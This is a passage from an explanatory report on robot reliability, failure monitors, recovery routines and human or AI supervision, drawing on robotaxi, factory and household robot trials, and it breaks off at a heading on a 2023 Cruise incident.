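Auto GCAS has the most convincing record and the narrowest task. The ground does not move, engineers can map it in advance, and one manoeuvre deals with nearly every case. Engineers designed the system to prevent up to 98% of past crashes, which was possible only because they had those crashes to study. The design doesn't transfer easily even to other aircraft. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS)*, drew on 53 test flights of a version for light aircraft, which exposed critical deficiencies in the software. They think such systems will save lives but want every pilot to be able to disconnect them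 immediately, because a false activation could crash an aircraft that was in no danger. Lyons and colleagues add that pilots who trust the system too much may fly more aggressively.

A surgical robot could similarly pull its blade back automatically at a boundary, but organs shift, unlike the ground that Auto GCAS is designed to avoid. For surgery, Auto GCAS is evidence for letting a machine make one well-tested emergency movement without human approval, but not for letting it plan the operation.

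Waymo's cars have the broadest task of the four because they share the road with people, whose behavior is hard to predict. Their record is the best evidence that a robot can do varied and dangerous work without anyone watching continuously. Teoh and colleagues warn that the results may not hold for new places or other companies. The good record on city streets also did not extend to freeways, which California closed to the cars in November 2026 after several drove into a construction zone.

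### The staff behind driverless services

Sceptics reply that most "driverless" services still employ people to help the vehicles. If the cars could do without them, the companies would presumably save the wages. The federal crash data make the role of these people hard to judge. Teoh and colleagues found that the database lists Waymo's driverless cars as having no operator, although the company is known to use remote assistance. It lists those of Cruise, a rival that has since closed its robotaxi service, as having a remote operator. It also does not distinguish between people who steer remotely and those who only give advice.

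Waymo answers that remote assistance has been part of the design from the beginning and has helped it expand safely. An outside audit found that the programme follows industry best practices and that the cars count as autonomous under them. That definition matters less than what remote staff can do in the seconds before a crash. Waymo reports 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, by far the largest reduction of any crash type. Such a crash is usually over in a second or two, before remote staff could receive a question and reply. The car has to brake and steer by itself, so remote staff probably deserve little direct credit for the reduction.

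The staff who assist Waymo's cars remotely may deserve some indirect credit for its safety record. A worker who explains a confusing lane closure may keep the car out of a dangerous position a minute later, and the crash rates would not show this. Defenders of driverless cars also insist on comparing whole systems, and Waymo's system includes its staff. Its record is good evidence for removing the person who watches constantly, at least on streets like those where the cars already drive. Whether the cars could also operate without remote staff depends on how often they request help and what they do when none comes.

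## How the risk of failure grows with the length of an operation

How often a robot needs help depends on how often it makes mistakes and how long it works. A robot that rarely fails at any one step can still fail at most long jobs, because they give it many chances to go wrong. Two formulas describe how the risk grows, one for work done in steps and one for robots that run for hours. Both make assumptions that don't hold for real robots, so they overestimate the risk in some cases and underestimate it in others.

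### Many steps in a row

Suppose a task has *n* steps, the robot completes each one with probability *p*, and no step affects the others. The probabilities multiply, so the robot completes the whole task with probability *p*ⁿ. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a 50-step task succeeds about 61% of the time.

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | almost never |
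| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% |

When the total risk is small, it roughly equals the number of steps times the risk at each step. To finish a 50-step task 99% of the time, a robot can therefore fail at only about one step in 5,000. A demonstration can't establish that level of reliability, because even a robot that fails at 1% of its steps has a 37% chance of completing two runs, or 100 steps, without a failure. In September 2026, Understanding AI judged that robot models were not yet reliable enough to carry out tens or hundreds of different subtasks in a row, and noted that the most impressive demonstrations involved work that takes a person several minutes at most.

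The formula assumes that every slip ends the task, but a person who drops a screw usually picks it up and carries on. In *Designing for Error Recovery in Human-Robot Interaction*, Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin (2026) consider robots that sort radioactive waste inside sealed boxes. In their simplified example, a robot fails at a task 5% of the time, and its one attempt to recover also fails 5% of the time, so only 0.25% of tasks end in failure. The robot would complete 50 such tasks in a row 8% of the time without recovery and 88% of the time with it.

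More generally, if a robot repairs a share *s* of its slips, the risk of failure at each step falls from 1 − *p* to (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*). If each step succeeds 99% of the time and the robot repairs 80% of its slips, the risk per step falls from 1% to 0.2%, and the 50-step task succeeds about 90% of the time instead of 61%. Without repairs, engineers would have to make every step five times less likely to fail to get the same result, which may well be harder than teaching the robot to repair its slips, for example by picking up a screw it has dropped.

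### Hours instead of steps

Some work, such as a patrol, has no natural steps, so the mean time between failures, *M*, is more convenient. If the risk is the same in every minute and we divide *t* hours of running into *k* short intervals, the probability that the robot fails in any one interval is about *t*/(*kM*). The probability that it gets through all of them is about (1 − *t*/(*kM*))ᵏ, which approaches exp(−*t*/*M*) as the intervals get shorter. Here exp means the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power in brackets.

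If a robot's failure rate is constant and its mean time between failures is 20 hours, it has a 67% chance of completing an eight-hour shift without a failure. Its chance of lasting 20 hours is only 37%, because a few very long runs raise the average.

The two formulas are almost the same because in both, the chance of finishing without a failure depends on the expected number of failures. Fifty steps with a 1% risk each produce an expected 0.5 failures, as do three hours of running for a robot that fails once every six hours on average. The chance of finishing without a failure is about 61% in both cases.

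Carlson's 2004 thesis, *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field*, examined 44 failures from 13 studies of ground robots for urban search and rescue and for military operations in cities. The mean time between failures was 6 to 20 hours, depending on what counted as a failure, so the chance of completing an eight-hour shift without one was between 26% and 67%. The most common sources of physical failure were control systems and effectors, the parts that act on the robot's surroundings. In two of the studies, two-thirds of the failures could be repaired in the field. In another, 94% of failures halted the task until the repair was complete. Robots this old are a poor guide to current hardware, but anyone who quotes a mean time between failures still has to define failure.

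The assumption of constant risk also needs care. In *Towards a Predictive Model of Mobile Robot Reliability*, Stancliff, Dolan and Trebi-Ollennu (2005) extended the measure so that the failure rate depends on operating conditions. For example, a hypothetical robot might fail on average every 20 hours on pavement and every 4 hours on rubble. A mission with two hours on pavement and one on rubble would have 0.35 expected failures and a 70% chance of finishing without one. Using the pavement rate for all three hours would put that chance at 86%.

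### Household chores

Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, published one of the stricter recent tests in September 2026. Its robots, running a learned policy called Helix 2.5, had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, fold towels, or make a bed in 30 San Francisco Bay Area homes where the company had collected no data. According to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026), the robots had at most one minute per toy and three minutes per towel. They got no credit for finishing part of a chore, and an attempt counted as a failure if anyone had to intervene for safety.

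Леви reported in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении* that the robots completed 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%. An otherwise identical policy without prior training on recordings of people's everyday activities completed about 9%. The 56% includes some attempts in which the robots stepped back, shifted their stance or walked around the bed to correct a bad fold.

The step formula gives a rough idea of how reliable the robot must be at each part of a chore. If the toy task succeeded as often as the average chore, a robot with 14 toys to collect would have to succeed with about 96% of them. At the same rate per toy, its chance of collecting all of 28 toys would be 31%. The robot would complete all three chores 18% of the time if failures at one chore were independent of failures at the others. Figure cautions that general humanoid robotics remains unsolved, according to Market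 Business News.

These failures, such as leaving a toy on the floor, rarely hurt anyone and mostly waste the owner's time. The result is still relevant to more dangerous work because it measures how well a learned policy works in a new place without retraining, and robots sent to collapsed buildings or suspicious packages are usually in new places.

### Factory shifts

In the more regular setting of a Xiaomi car plant, a humanoid robot picks up self-tapping nuts from a feeder and sets them on a fixture, where another machine drives them into a part of the car's floor. In a three-hour test reported in March 2026, the robot succeeded in 90.2% of its attempts and kept up with a production cycle as short as 76 seconds. According to Nueva Región's *Xiaomi acaba de cruzar otra frontera tecnológica*, an attempt succeeded only if the robot placed the nuts on both sides of the part. If success was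 independent and equally likely on the two sides, the robot got each side right about 95% of the time.

By July the success rate had risen to 98%, within one percentage point of human workers, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026). Chip.pl (2026) calculated that if the cycle still takes 76 seconds, an eight-hour shift contains about 379 cycles, so the robot would fail nearly eight times per shift and a person nearly four. The table extends the calculation to the March result and to running time.

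| Who places the nuts | Success rate | Failures per eight-hour shift | Average time between failures | Chance of an hour without failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, March 2026 | 90.2% | 37 | 13 minutes | under 1% |
| Robot, July 2026 | 98% | 8 | 63 minutes | 38% |
| Person | about 99% | 4 | 127 minutes | 62% |

The July figure deserves less confidence than the March one. Inc. Russia points out that Xiaomi did not disclose how many operations the figure covered, how long the test lasted or how often engineers had to step in. The company could also take over the robot remotely. Inc. Russia describes the 99% as the standard for manual work, which may differ from what workers achieve on an ordinary day. The robot succeeded about 90% of the time on two newer tasks, sorting flexible side panels and folding empty parts bins.

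By the step formula, a person would complete a shift without a failure about 2% of the time, and the July robot would do so about once in 2,000 shifts. The factory still runs because someone can fix a failed placement. If each failure takes a technician five minutes, an assumed figure, the March robot would need about three hours of attention per shift and the July robot about 40 minutes, so one technician could look after several July robots.

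AgiBot, another Chinese company, claims that its robots succeeded in 99.99% of 64,828 operations while helping to produce 17,625 tablets, which would mean about six failures. Chip.pl warns against comparing this rate with Xiaomi's, because the tasks and counting methods differ and a fleet of AgiBot robots shared the work.

Figure's package-sorting run in May 2026 is the best counterexample to the idea that long operation makes serious failure nearly inevitable. Fox News' *Humanoid robots work nonstop in package test* reported that the company planned an eight-hour test of three robots but let it continue past 24 hours. After 64 hours, the fleet had sorted more than 80,000 packages, according to techAU's *Figure’s fleet of Humanoid Robots just sorted 80,000 packages in 64 hours*. A robot that got stuck could reset itself, and one that needed maintenance could leave while another took its place.

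The robots sometimes misjudged a grip or dropped a bag, but the run continued because one dropped bag does not affect the next package. Even a robot that mishandled 1% of packages, making about 800 errors, could have kept going. When packages are handled independently like this, the number of errors grows in proportion to the hours worked, and a business can plan for that. When each step depends on earlier ones, an error can also spoil all the steps after it.

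### When one step affects the next

Repeated tasks are often less independent than they look. Tommoro Robotics tested this in *Habilis-β* (2026), a report on its robot model of the same name. For one hour, a two-armed humanoid repeatedly took an item from each of two bins and dropped both into an open box moving along a conveyor. The testers recorded an intervention whenever the robot ran out of time or an operator had to stop it.

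Habilis-β completed 124 tasks in the hour and succeeded in 82.7% of its attempts. It needed 26 interventions, one every 137 seconds on average. At that rate, the running-time formula gives it about a 1% chance of working for ten minutes without help. The count may be slightly too high, since a robot that was about to finish when its time ran out also counted as needing help. But the staff shuffled the bins after five interventions in a row, which could have lowered the count by clearing up an awkward pile.

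Tommoro's researchers found in early experiments that models trained on separate demonstrations could do well in single trials but got worse quickly when they had to repeat the task. Each cycle starts from the scene the previous one left, and the bins eventually stop looking like the training examples. The researchers then recorded people repeating the task without resetting the scene, and combined these demonstrations with recordings of people steering the robot in unstructured play. With the new data, the success rate of the publicly available model π0.5 in the one-hour test rose from 19.6% to 67.5%. The experiment does not separate the effect of the repeated demonstrations from that of the play recordings.

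Drift of this kind makes *p*ⁿ overestimate the chance of success. If the risk in a 50-step task rises steadily from 1% at the first step to 3% at the last, the task succeeds 36% of the time, but an engineer who tested only the first few steps would predict 61%.

Tommoro also found that a faster robot can need help more often even if it gets no worse at the task. In simulation, a version of Habilis-β trained to move faster completed 573 tasks an hour instead of 251, with a slightly higher success rate. The average time between interventions fell from 72 to 39 seconds, but interventions per completed task also fell, from roughly 0.20 to 0.16. The hourly rate matters to the person answering the calls, but what matters to a patient is the rate per operation, so for high-stakes work a mean time between failures can be misleading unless the robot's speed is also reported.

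### Hidden errors, shared causes and permanent damage

The step formula also assumes that somebody can tell whether a step has succeeded. In Xiaomi's task, a nut that isn't properly centred on its pin can jam when the other machine tries to drive it in. A test that scored the placement by appearance would count it as a success, and the failure would show up only later. Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin likewise warn that small problems can compound into severe ones if nobody detects them. Late discovery also makes repair harder, because clearing a jam takes longer than reseating a loose nut, and a robot may no longer have a record of the step that caused it. The latest Physical Intelligence model that Understanding AI describes can keep a record of up to 15 minutes of its own work by compressing its observations into text.

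When failures share a cause, they tend to fall in the same operations, which leaves more operations without any. Suppose a robot fails only when its camera is clouded, which happens in one operation in 100 and ruins every step of it. Each step then fails 1% of the time, as in the first example, but the 50-step operation succeeds 99% of the time instead of 61%. Figure's chores may also fail together, since a cramped or badly lit home could cause several failures at once. If so, the robot would complete all three chores in a home more than 18% of the time.

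Recovery is least reliable when the cause of the first failure also affects the recovery. The 0.25% failure rate in Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin's example assumes that failing once doesn't make the robot more likely to fail again. But the sealed boxes in which their robots work often have small or clouded windows, and a robot that could not see the object the first time may not see it the second time either. Suppose that a poor view accounts for two of the five percentage points of failure and also defeats the retry. The failure rate after recovery is then 2.15%, almost nine times as high as 0.25%. A remote supervisor who looks through the same camera may not see the object either, and a shared cause can also overload the supervisors, as the San Francisco blackout did.

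An average repair rate can also hide steps where slips can't be repaired. Suppose an operation has 50 steps, each with a 1% chance of a slip. In 45 of the steps, the robot repairs 95% of its slips. The other five steps are cuts, where it can't repair any. The operation fails about 7% of the time, and the five cuts account for roughly 70% of that risk. The robot repairs about 86% of its slips overall, which is better than the 80% in the earlier example, but this average doesn't show which steps carry most of the remaining risk.

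### What a supervisor is worth

We can use the same arithmetic to calculate how much a human supervisor reduces the risk. Let *P* be the chance that the operation fails without a supervisor. If the supervisor notices a share *d* of the failures in time to act and repairs a share *r* of those, the chance of failure falls to *P*(1 − *dr*). Because the two shares multiply, a supervisor who notices 70% of failures in time and repairs 80% of those prevents only 56% of failures.

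Supervision costs *C* per operation, including wages and the delay it often causes. The supervisor also has a probability *h* of causing a failure by stepping in when the robot would have succeeded. If every failure costs *L*, the supervisor's net value is (*Pdr* − *h*)*L* − *C* per operation.

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. Without a supervisor, an operation fails 10% of the time, about the rate in the 50-step task after the robot's own repairs. Each failure costs $50,000. The supervisor prevents 56% of failures, causes a new one in 1% of operations, and costs $300 per operation. Over 100 operations, the supervisor prevents 5.6 failures and causes 1, so the failure rate falls from 10% to 5.4%. This saves $2,300 per operation, or $2,000 after subtracting the cost of the supervisor.

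Now suppose engineers improve the robot until it fails only 1% of the time on its own, while the supervisor stays the same. The supervisor now prevents 0.56 failures per 100 operations but still causes 1, which raises the failure rate to 1.44%. Supervision loses $520 per operation. With these numbers, the supervisor is worth having only if the robot alone would fail more than about 2.9% of the time.

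Higher stakes strengthen the case for a supervisor, but only up to a point. If a failure costs $5 million, the $300 hardly matters, and the threshold falls from 2.9% to 1.8%. It goes no lower because the supervisor's own mistakes also become more expensive. Once the cost of watching is negligible, the supervisor reduces risk only if *Pdr* is greater than *h*, however large the loss. For a very reliable robot in a very dangerous job, making interventions safer may therefore help more than making the supervisor more watchful. Where the robot has a safe state, for example, the rules could let the supervisor pause it but not steer it, so that a mistaken intervention would only delay the work by a few minutes. This would not work in a task where pausing does harm.

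The supervisor's *d* depends partly on the robot, although the formula treats it as fixed. A robot that repairs 80% of its own slips probably repairs the easy ones, and the rest may include the hidden errors and clouded cameras that a person would also miss. If the supervisor notices 30% of these harder failures instead of 70%, the value in the first example falls from $2,000 to $400. People may also watch less closely when failures are rare.

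In cheap, repetitive work, the decision to have someone watch a robot usually depends on what the watching costs. If a failed nut costs $20 in lost time, a supervisor at the July version of Xiaomi's station could save at most about $160 in a shift, so it makes more sense to have a technician on call for many stations. The household robot company 1X plans something between constant supervision and on-call help, according to Market Business News. Customers will be able to schedule a remote expert to supervise their robot through unfamiliar or complicated chores, and the robot will do simpler ones on its own.

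Selective supervision can help even more when a few steps account for most of the risk. Suppose a person had to approve each cut in the five-cut operation before the robot made it. If that person rejected 70% of the bad cuts and none of the good ones, the failure rate would fall from 7% to just under 4%, even though the robot would do the other 45 steps unsupervised.

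## Whether robots can notice and repair their own failures

The arithmetic above assumed that a robot can repair some share of its own slips, such as 80%. To repair a slip, a robot has to notice it in time to act, choose the right correction, and have the skill to carry it out. Recent experiments suggest that robots and their software now notice most failures, though often late, and are much worse at repairing them.

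### What a robot can sense

Some failures show up directly in a robot's sensors, but others become visible only when a person or a program compares the scene with what the robot should have done. Most of the examples in the table come from two projects of late 2026. In *Body and Soul*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model oversee robots in simulated kitchens. In *Recova*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) taught real robots to repair their own mistakes.

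| Failure | Example | What can reveal it | What can hide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken hardware | A motor stops or the battery runs down | Motor current, joint positions, battery voltage | A crash of the computer that reads the sensors |
| Dropped or jammed part | A ring catches on the tip of a peg | Gripper width, contact force, a camera | The robot's own arm, if it blocks the view |
| Misread scene | The robot treats a blocked handle as reachable | A second camera or a depth sensor | A check that uses the same misleading image |
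| Wrong object | The robot picks up a knife instead of a peeler | A comparison of the object with the instruction | A firm, steady grip |
| Steps out of order | The robot stirs a pot while an ingredient is still on the counter | A record of the steps already done | A stirring motion that is correct in itself |
| Task that looks finished but is not | The robot touches the tap and withdraws, but no water runs | A check of the result | An arm that has made all the usual movements |

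A robot that detects broken hardware can seldom fix it. *Failure Recovery with Shared Autonomy* (Sankaran, Pitzer and Osentoski, 2012) classes hardware, electronic and battery faults, as well as operating system crashes, as failures that software cannot recover from. Someone has to repair the robot and restart it.

Robots often fail at tasks even when their hardware works perfectly. Shen and colleagues examined 193 failed runs of Xiaomi-Robotics-1, a learned policy, in a kitchen simulator. They estimated that 53% of its failures were physical, such as a missed grasp. In another 24% the robot chose the wrong target, and in 19% it lost track of the order of steps or of its progress. Every joint and gripper sensor may give normal readings during these last two kinds of failure, which make up 43% of the total, so a monitor also needs access to the instruction to detect them.

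### From camera images to an alarm

Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *RoboMonitor*, built a runtime monitor at Siemens that needs only the task instruction and camera images. Monitors of this kind work in four steps:

1. The monitor collects a short window of observations. RoboMonitor uses images from two or three cameras at the eight most recent time steps, since a single image can't show whether an arm is moving or stuck.
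2. A neural network turns the window into scores. RoboMonitor's network estimates which phase the task has reached, such as picking up or handing over, and how likely it is that the task has failed or is complete. This takes about 0.2 seconds.
3. A program compares the failure score with a threshold and raises an alarm if the score is higher.
4. The alarm starts a recovery routine, such as opening the gripper and trying the grasp again, or calls a person.

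Other monitors compute their scores from the robot policy itself. Some measure how much each new series of planned movements differs from the previous one where the two overlap. In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) trained a network to recognise signs of failure in the policy's internal features.

Gu and colleagues set the threshold with a form of conformal prediction, the method KnowNo uses to decide when a robot should ask for help. They recorded the failure score throughout a set of successful runs and drew a curve that a chosen share of those runs, for example 95%, stayed below. A new run that crosses the curve triggers an alarm, so about 5% of successful runs should trigger a false alarm. The curve changes over the course of a task because scores rise and fall even in successful runs. *FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) uses the same method.

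The calibration is less dependable on new tasks. Gu and colleagues tested their monitor on tasks they had not used for training or calibration. The false-alarm rate was close to its target on two sets of tests and above it on three. They suggest scores on a new task may follow a different distribution.

Kim and colleagues sort safety claims by the evidence behind them. A formal guarantee is a proof that holds within an explicit model. For example, engineers can prove that a software filter will keep an arm out of a forbidden region, provided the arm moves as their equations predict. Statistical support is a bound on a probability that holds as long as new situations resemble the data used to calculate it. Empirical results are what happened in particular tests, and they give no assurance about rare cases. SAFE and FailureSpot have statistical support for their false-alarm rates, but only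 empirical results on how many failures they catch.

In the survey, work on detecting and blocking dangers during a task has all three kinds of evidence, but work on restoring a task after a failure has only empirical evidence. All the repair experiments described below also provide only empirical evidence. Proofs are difficult to obtain because a repair usually involves contact, and friction, slipping and jamming are hard to model.

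### Missed failures and false alarms

A lower threshold catches more failures and catches them earlier, but also interrupts more runs that would have succeeded. The best setting depends on how serious a missed or late detection is compared with an unnecessary interruption. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) worked this out for simulated robots whose monitor stops a run and restarts the task.

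One of their robots failed 13.7% of the time, and each failed run used all of its 220 time steps. They assumed that resetting the scene takes ten times as long as a typical successful run. A monitor that stopped every doomed run at once would then save about 0.23 resets' worth of time per failure. Each false alarm would waste about 1.24 resets' worth, because it causes an unnecessary reset and another attempt. Since about six runs succeed for every one that fails, even this monitor would only break even if it raised false alarms on about 3% of successful runs.

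Real monitors did worse. A simple one tracked the time since the gripper last moved more than a centimetre. It was tuned to raise false alarms in 5% of successful runs, but did so in 7.25% of new ones. It caught 88% of failures, but on average only at step 133, when most of the time was gone. Detecting failures that late lowered its break-even false-alarm rate to 1%, so acting on its alarms was worse than ignoring them. On the two strongest robots, none of the four types of monitor clearly beat ignoring every alarm. One type did help in some tests of deliberately weakened robots, and it helped most when the robot failed 34% of the time.

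These results apply to failures that do little harm. Every failed run in the study ran out of time, so a missed failure wasted a few seconds and hurt nobody. If each failure also did damage as bad as ten resets, and an alarm always came in time to prevent that damage, then by the same reasoning the gripper monitor could interrupt about half of all successful runs before it did more harm than good. Frequent false alarms may therefore be tolerable in dangerous work if the robot can stop safely and people keep taking the alarms seriously.

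Alarms may not come in time. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues saved the simulator's state throughout each run and restarted the robot from these saved states 128,340 times. Only 14 of one robot's 66 failed runs contained a moment from which the robot had at least an even chance of succeeding if it carried on. In those 14 runs, the last such moment typically came soon after the first attempt to grasp the object. Where the robot later dropped the object, the last such moment was typically 34 steps before the drop, so a person who waited until something looked wrong would also have been too late.

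The researchers improved the odds of recovery with a simple routine that froze the arm, opened the gripper if it was closed, and backed away before the policy resumed. When the options were to run this routine or carry on, 34 of the 66 failed runs contained a recoverable moment. But on a weakened version of the same robot, the routine reduced the number of recoverable runs from 50 to 43 out of 51. Whether a failure is recoverable depends on the available repair as much as on the state of the scene.

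### What happens when robots try to recover

In *LIBERO-RECOVER*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested recovery separately from ordinary success. They ran several learned policies on a standard set of simulated tasks, collected 2,178 naturally occurring failures, and measured how often a policy could still finish the task from the point of failure. The table shows the results for OpenVLA-OFT, which succeeds 94% to 98% of the time when it starts from an undisturbed scene. The ranges cover four groups of tasks.

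| What the recovery requires | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Trying the same action again | 39–57% |
| Adjusting the action because the object has moved a little | 12–42% |
| Putting an object right before resuming, such as a displaced bowl | 9–25% |
| Clearing away something that the task did not involve | 0–9% |

Even a plain retry failed about half the time, probably because policies learn mostly from successful demonstrations, which rarely show what to do after a mistake. Adding 3,184 human-guided recoveries to the training data raised OpenVLA-OFT's overall recovery rate by only one to four percentage points. Robots also recovered more often when they made fewer movements before looking at the scene again.

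Robots do better when engineers supply the repairs and the task is narrow. A 2012 system by Sankaran and colleagues ran on a PR2, a two-armed research robot. It divided a task into actions, each with a list of conditions that had to hold first. Before grasping a cup, for example, the robot had to detect it, map the obstacles around it and empty its gripper. When an action failed, the software tried to restore these conditions or returned to an earlier action that had none. It also tracked each action's failure rate. If the action rarely failed, the software kept trying. If it failed moderately often, the software called a person after one unsuccessful repair, and if it failed often, the software called at once. The person could outline the object on the camera image, steer the arm, or send the robot to another step.

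In 150 runs of moving objects on a table, the software made 39 recoveries and a person stepped in 6 times. In 100 runs of fetching a drink from a refrigerator, the software made 46 recoveries and a person stepped in 9 times. The researchers concluded that the system cut human interventions from 26% to 4% of runs in the first task and from 46% to 9% in the second. The 26% and 46% figures are based on the assumption that every run the software rescued would otherwise have needed a person, not on a separate test without the software. The system relied on the robot to detect its own failures, so the experiment tested only the repairs.

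RoboMonitor detects robots' failures so that predefined routines can repair them. Ajith and colleagues used it on a pair of real robot arms that picked up a reel, passed it from one to the other and placed it in a box. In 40 trials, 18 failures occurred. The monitor detected 15, and the routines repaired 13 of those, or 72% of all failures. The robots completed 35 trials. If each failure occurred in a different trial, they would have completed only 22 without the repairs. In a simulated tool-sorting task, the monitor detected 11 of 12 failures, and the routines repaired all 11.

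There were no false alarms in either test, although 40 trials without one are compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. The monitor did less well on a harder set of recordings, which included runs in which people steered the robots and errors occurred. Although it identified the phase of the task correctly 93% of the time after training on 52 labelled runs, its average precision at detecting failures was only 46%. This measure falls when a monitor misses failures or raises false alarms, and a perfect monitor would score 100%. With 100 labelled runs, the monitor's average precision reached 72%.

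### A limited attempt, then a person

Engineers can write repairs only for failures they expect. Liu, Cheng and colleagues therefore built Recova to learn new repairs from people and from simulation, while limiting how long the robot may keep trying by itself. The robot has one learned policy for the task and another for repairs. A general-purpose AI model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, watches through four cameras and coordinates them:

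1. Before the first attempt, the model turns the instruction into an explicit condition for success. For stacking rings, the condition is that all four rings sit on the peg in order of size.
2. While the robot works, the model checks every 10 seconds whether to intervene. Every 20 seconds, the robot holds still while the model checks whether the task is complete.
3. If the robot is stuck but has disturbed nothing, a person finishes the task.
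4. If the scene needs correcting and the robot has learned the repair, such as pushing down a stuck ring, it gets one attempt of at most 50 seconds.
5. The model compares the result with images of the original scene. If the scene is ready, the robot starts the task again. If it isn't, or if the robot hasn't learned the repair, a person makes it.
6. If the model has to interrupt two attempts in a row, a person demonstrates the whole task.

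When a robot calls for help, the person's demonstration becomes training data, so each call may prevent a later one. Fixed limits on retries mean that the robot doesn't have to judge its own chances of success, which current models do badly. The limits also prevent endless retries, which can make a small mess worse.

On four tasks with 20 trials each, the success rate rose from 24% to 78% after the task policy trained on the collected data, and to 88% when the robot could also use its learned repairs. Most of the gain came from doing the task itself better. The repairs added eight successes in 80 trials, few enough that luck may explain part of the difference.

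On one task, drawing a tile in mahjong, people had to take over in seven of eight episodes in the first round of training and in none of seven in the fourth. Seven episodes are too few to show that the robot no longer needed help. In a later 14-minute session, one operator supervised four robots, and human control took up 11% of the robots' combined time.

The model's median intervention check took 4.5 seconds, so a mistake made just after one check began might continue for nearly 15 seconds before the robot responded.

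### An AI model as the supervisor

Recova still depends on a person for whatever its robots haven't learned. Shen and colleagues tested a system without human supervision, RoboHarness-Zero, in which OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra supervises a robot policy in a kitchen simulator. The policy receives the whole instruction and controls the robot by default. After about eight seconds of simulated movement, the model receives images from three cameras and checks for progress on the current step, for example whether the gripper is at least two centimetres closer to its target than before.

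If the robot has made no progress or is handling the wrong object, the model first rewords the instruction. After two physical failures on the same step, or sooner after a serious error such as dropping an object, it can write a short program that moves the arm directly. In one run, the robot was supposed to put a tool for peeling a cucumber on a cutting board but reached for a knife. The model reworded the instruction to specify "the green-handled peeler", but the robot still delivered the knife. The model then moved the gripper to the peeler and handed back control, and the robot completed the task.

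Xiaomi-Robotics-1 completed 115 of 200 kitchen tasks (57.5%) alone and 141 (70.5%) with an AI supervisor. With the supervisor, it completed 37 of the 85 tasks it had failed alone, but failed 11 it had completed alone. The share of initially failed tasks it completed with the supervisor varied with the cause of the original failure.

| Why the robot failed alone | Failures | Completed with the AI supervisor |
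|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | 20 | 6 (30%) |
| Wrong order, or lost track of progress | 9 | 5 (56%) |
| Physical failure on a task it had completed before | 40 | 22 (55%) |
| Physical failure on a task it had never completed | 10 | 2 (20%) |
| Unclear | 6 | 2 (33%) |

The low rescue rate for wrong targets is surprising because the researchers built the system mainly to correct bad decisions. Part of the explanation is that many physical failures needed only another try. In a control test without the AI supervisor, a program repeated the original instruction every eight seconds, and the robot completed 17 of the 85 tasks it had failed before. It also failed 19 that it had completed before, so its overall score hardly changed. The control reproduced 15 of the supervisor's 37 rescues, so the other 22 probably depended partly on the model's judgement.

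The AI supervisor may not have caused the 11 lost successes. The robot also failed all 11 tasks in the same control test, so it may have succeeded by luck the first time. Still, the supervisor had intervened in all 11 and taken over the arm in nine, and some of its interventions were plainly clumsy. In three cases a corrective grasp missed and the control tool then kept the gripper closed, which prevented a second attempt. In another, the supervisor told the robot to fetch a spatula that the robot was already using.

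Shen and colleagues conclude that supervision breaks down after the model intervenes rather than before. The model intervened in 46 of the 48 tasks that the robot failed both with and without supervision, so it rarely missed trouble entirely. The failure usually came in the corrective grasp, the retry, or the return of control to the policy. In a separate review of 35 failed actions under a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol, the robot completed only 11 after an intervention. Runs in which the model took over the arm succeeded less often (20 of 65) than runs in which it reworded the instruction (19 of 31), though it generally took over only after harder failures.

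This evidence shows that the AI supervisor noticed most failures, but not whether it noticed them in time, because the researchers had no independent record of when each robot got stuck. The simulator restarts in *RESCUE* suggest that a robot can lose its chance of success well before anything looks wrong, so some repairs that seem to have failed because they were clumsy may have come too late.

A person might do better than an AI supervisor, particularly at repairs, because an operator can improvise a movement that neither the policy nor the model's program can produce. Neither Recova nor RoboHarness-Zero included a comparison with a person supervising the same robots. Kim and colleagues regard handing control to a person as the most reliable response when a robot can't safely continue alone. However, an AI supervisor can check every few seconds without getting bored, and one that works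 on one robot may work on others. The same rules added 8 to 10 percentage points to the success rates of four other policies and turned only one of their 59 successes into a failure.

Speed is a more immediate obstacle. The supervisor needed an average of 71 requests to GPT-6 Astra per task, and waiting for the answers took up 87% of the running time. Such delays are harmless in a simulated kitchen that can stand still, but dangerous when a patient is bleeding. A small monitor such as RoboMonitor can react in a fifth of a second, but only with repairs prepared in advance. Shen and colleagues suggest that a small model could watch routine progress and call a larger one when a step needs repair. That would save time on ordinary steps, but the robot would still need a safe state to wait in while the larger model responds.

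An AI supervisor, like a human one, becomes less useful as the robot improves. If a robot succeeds 95% of the time alone, and the supervisor rescues 43.5% of its failures, as GPT-6 Astra did, the robot must keep about 98% of its original successes. Otherwise, supervision lowers its success rate. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 kept 90.4%, which would lower the rate from 95% to 88%. A reliable robot would probably keep more because it would stall less often. On the simplest kitchen tasks, where Xiaomi-Robotics-1 succeeded 82% of the time alone, it kept 96.6% of its successes.

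## What happened when robots failed and help was missing

In the experiments above, a robot that got stuck could usually stand still without hurting anyone. A robotaxi can get stuck on a public road, in the middle of traffic, with nobody on board to take over. Regulators, city officials and reporters have documented several robotaxi failures in detail, which makes them good evidence of what happens when help is missing. In San Francisco's 2025 blackout and in the Chinese city of Wuhan in 2026, cars stopped in the road and waited for help that came late. A Cruise car in 2023 and several Waymo cars on freeways in 2026 kept moving when they should have stopped.

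### Cruise, October 2023

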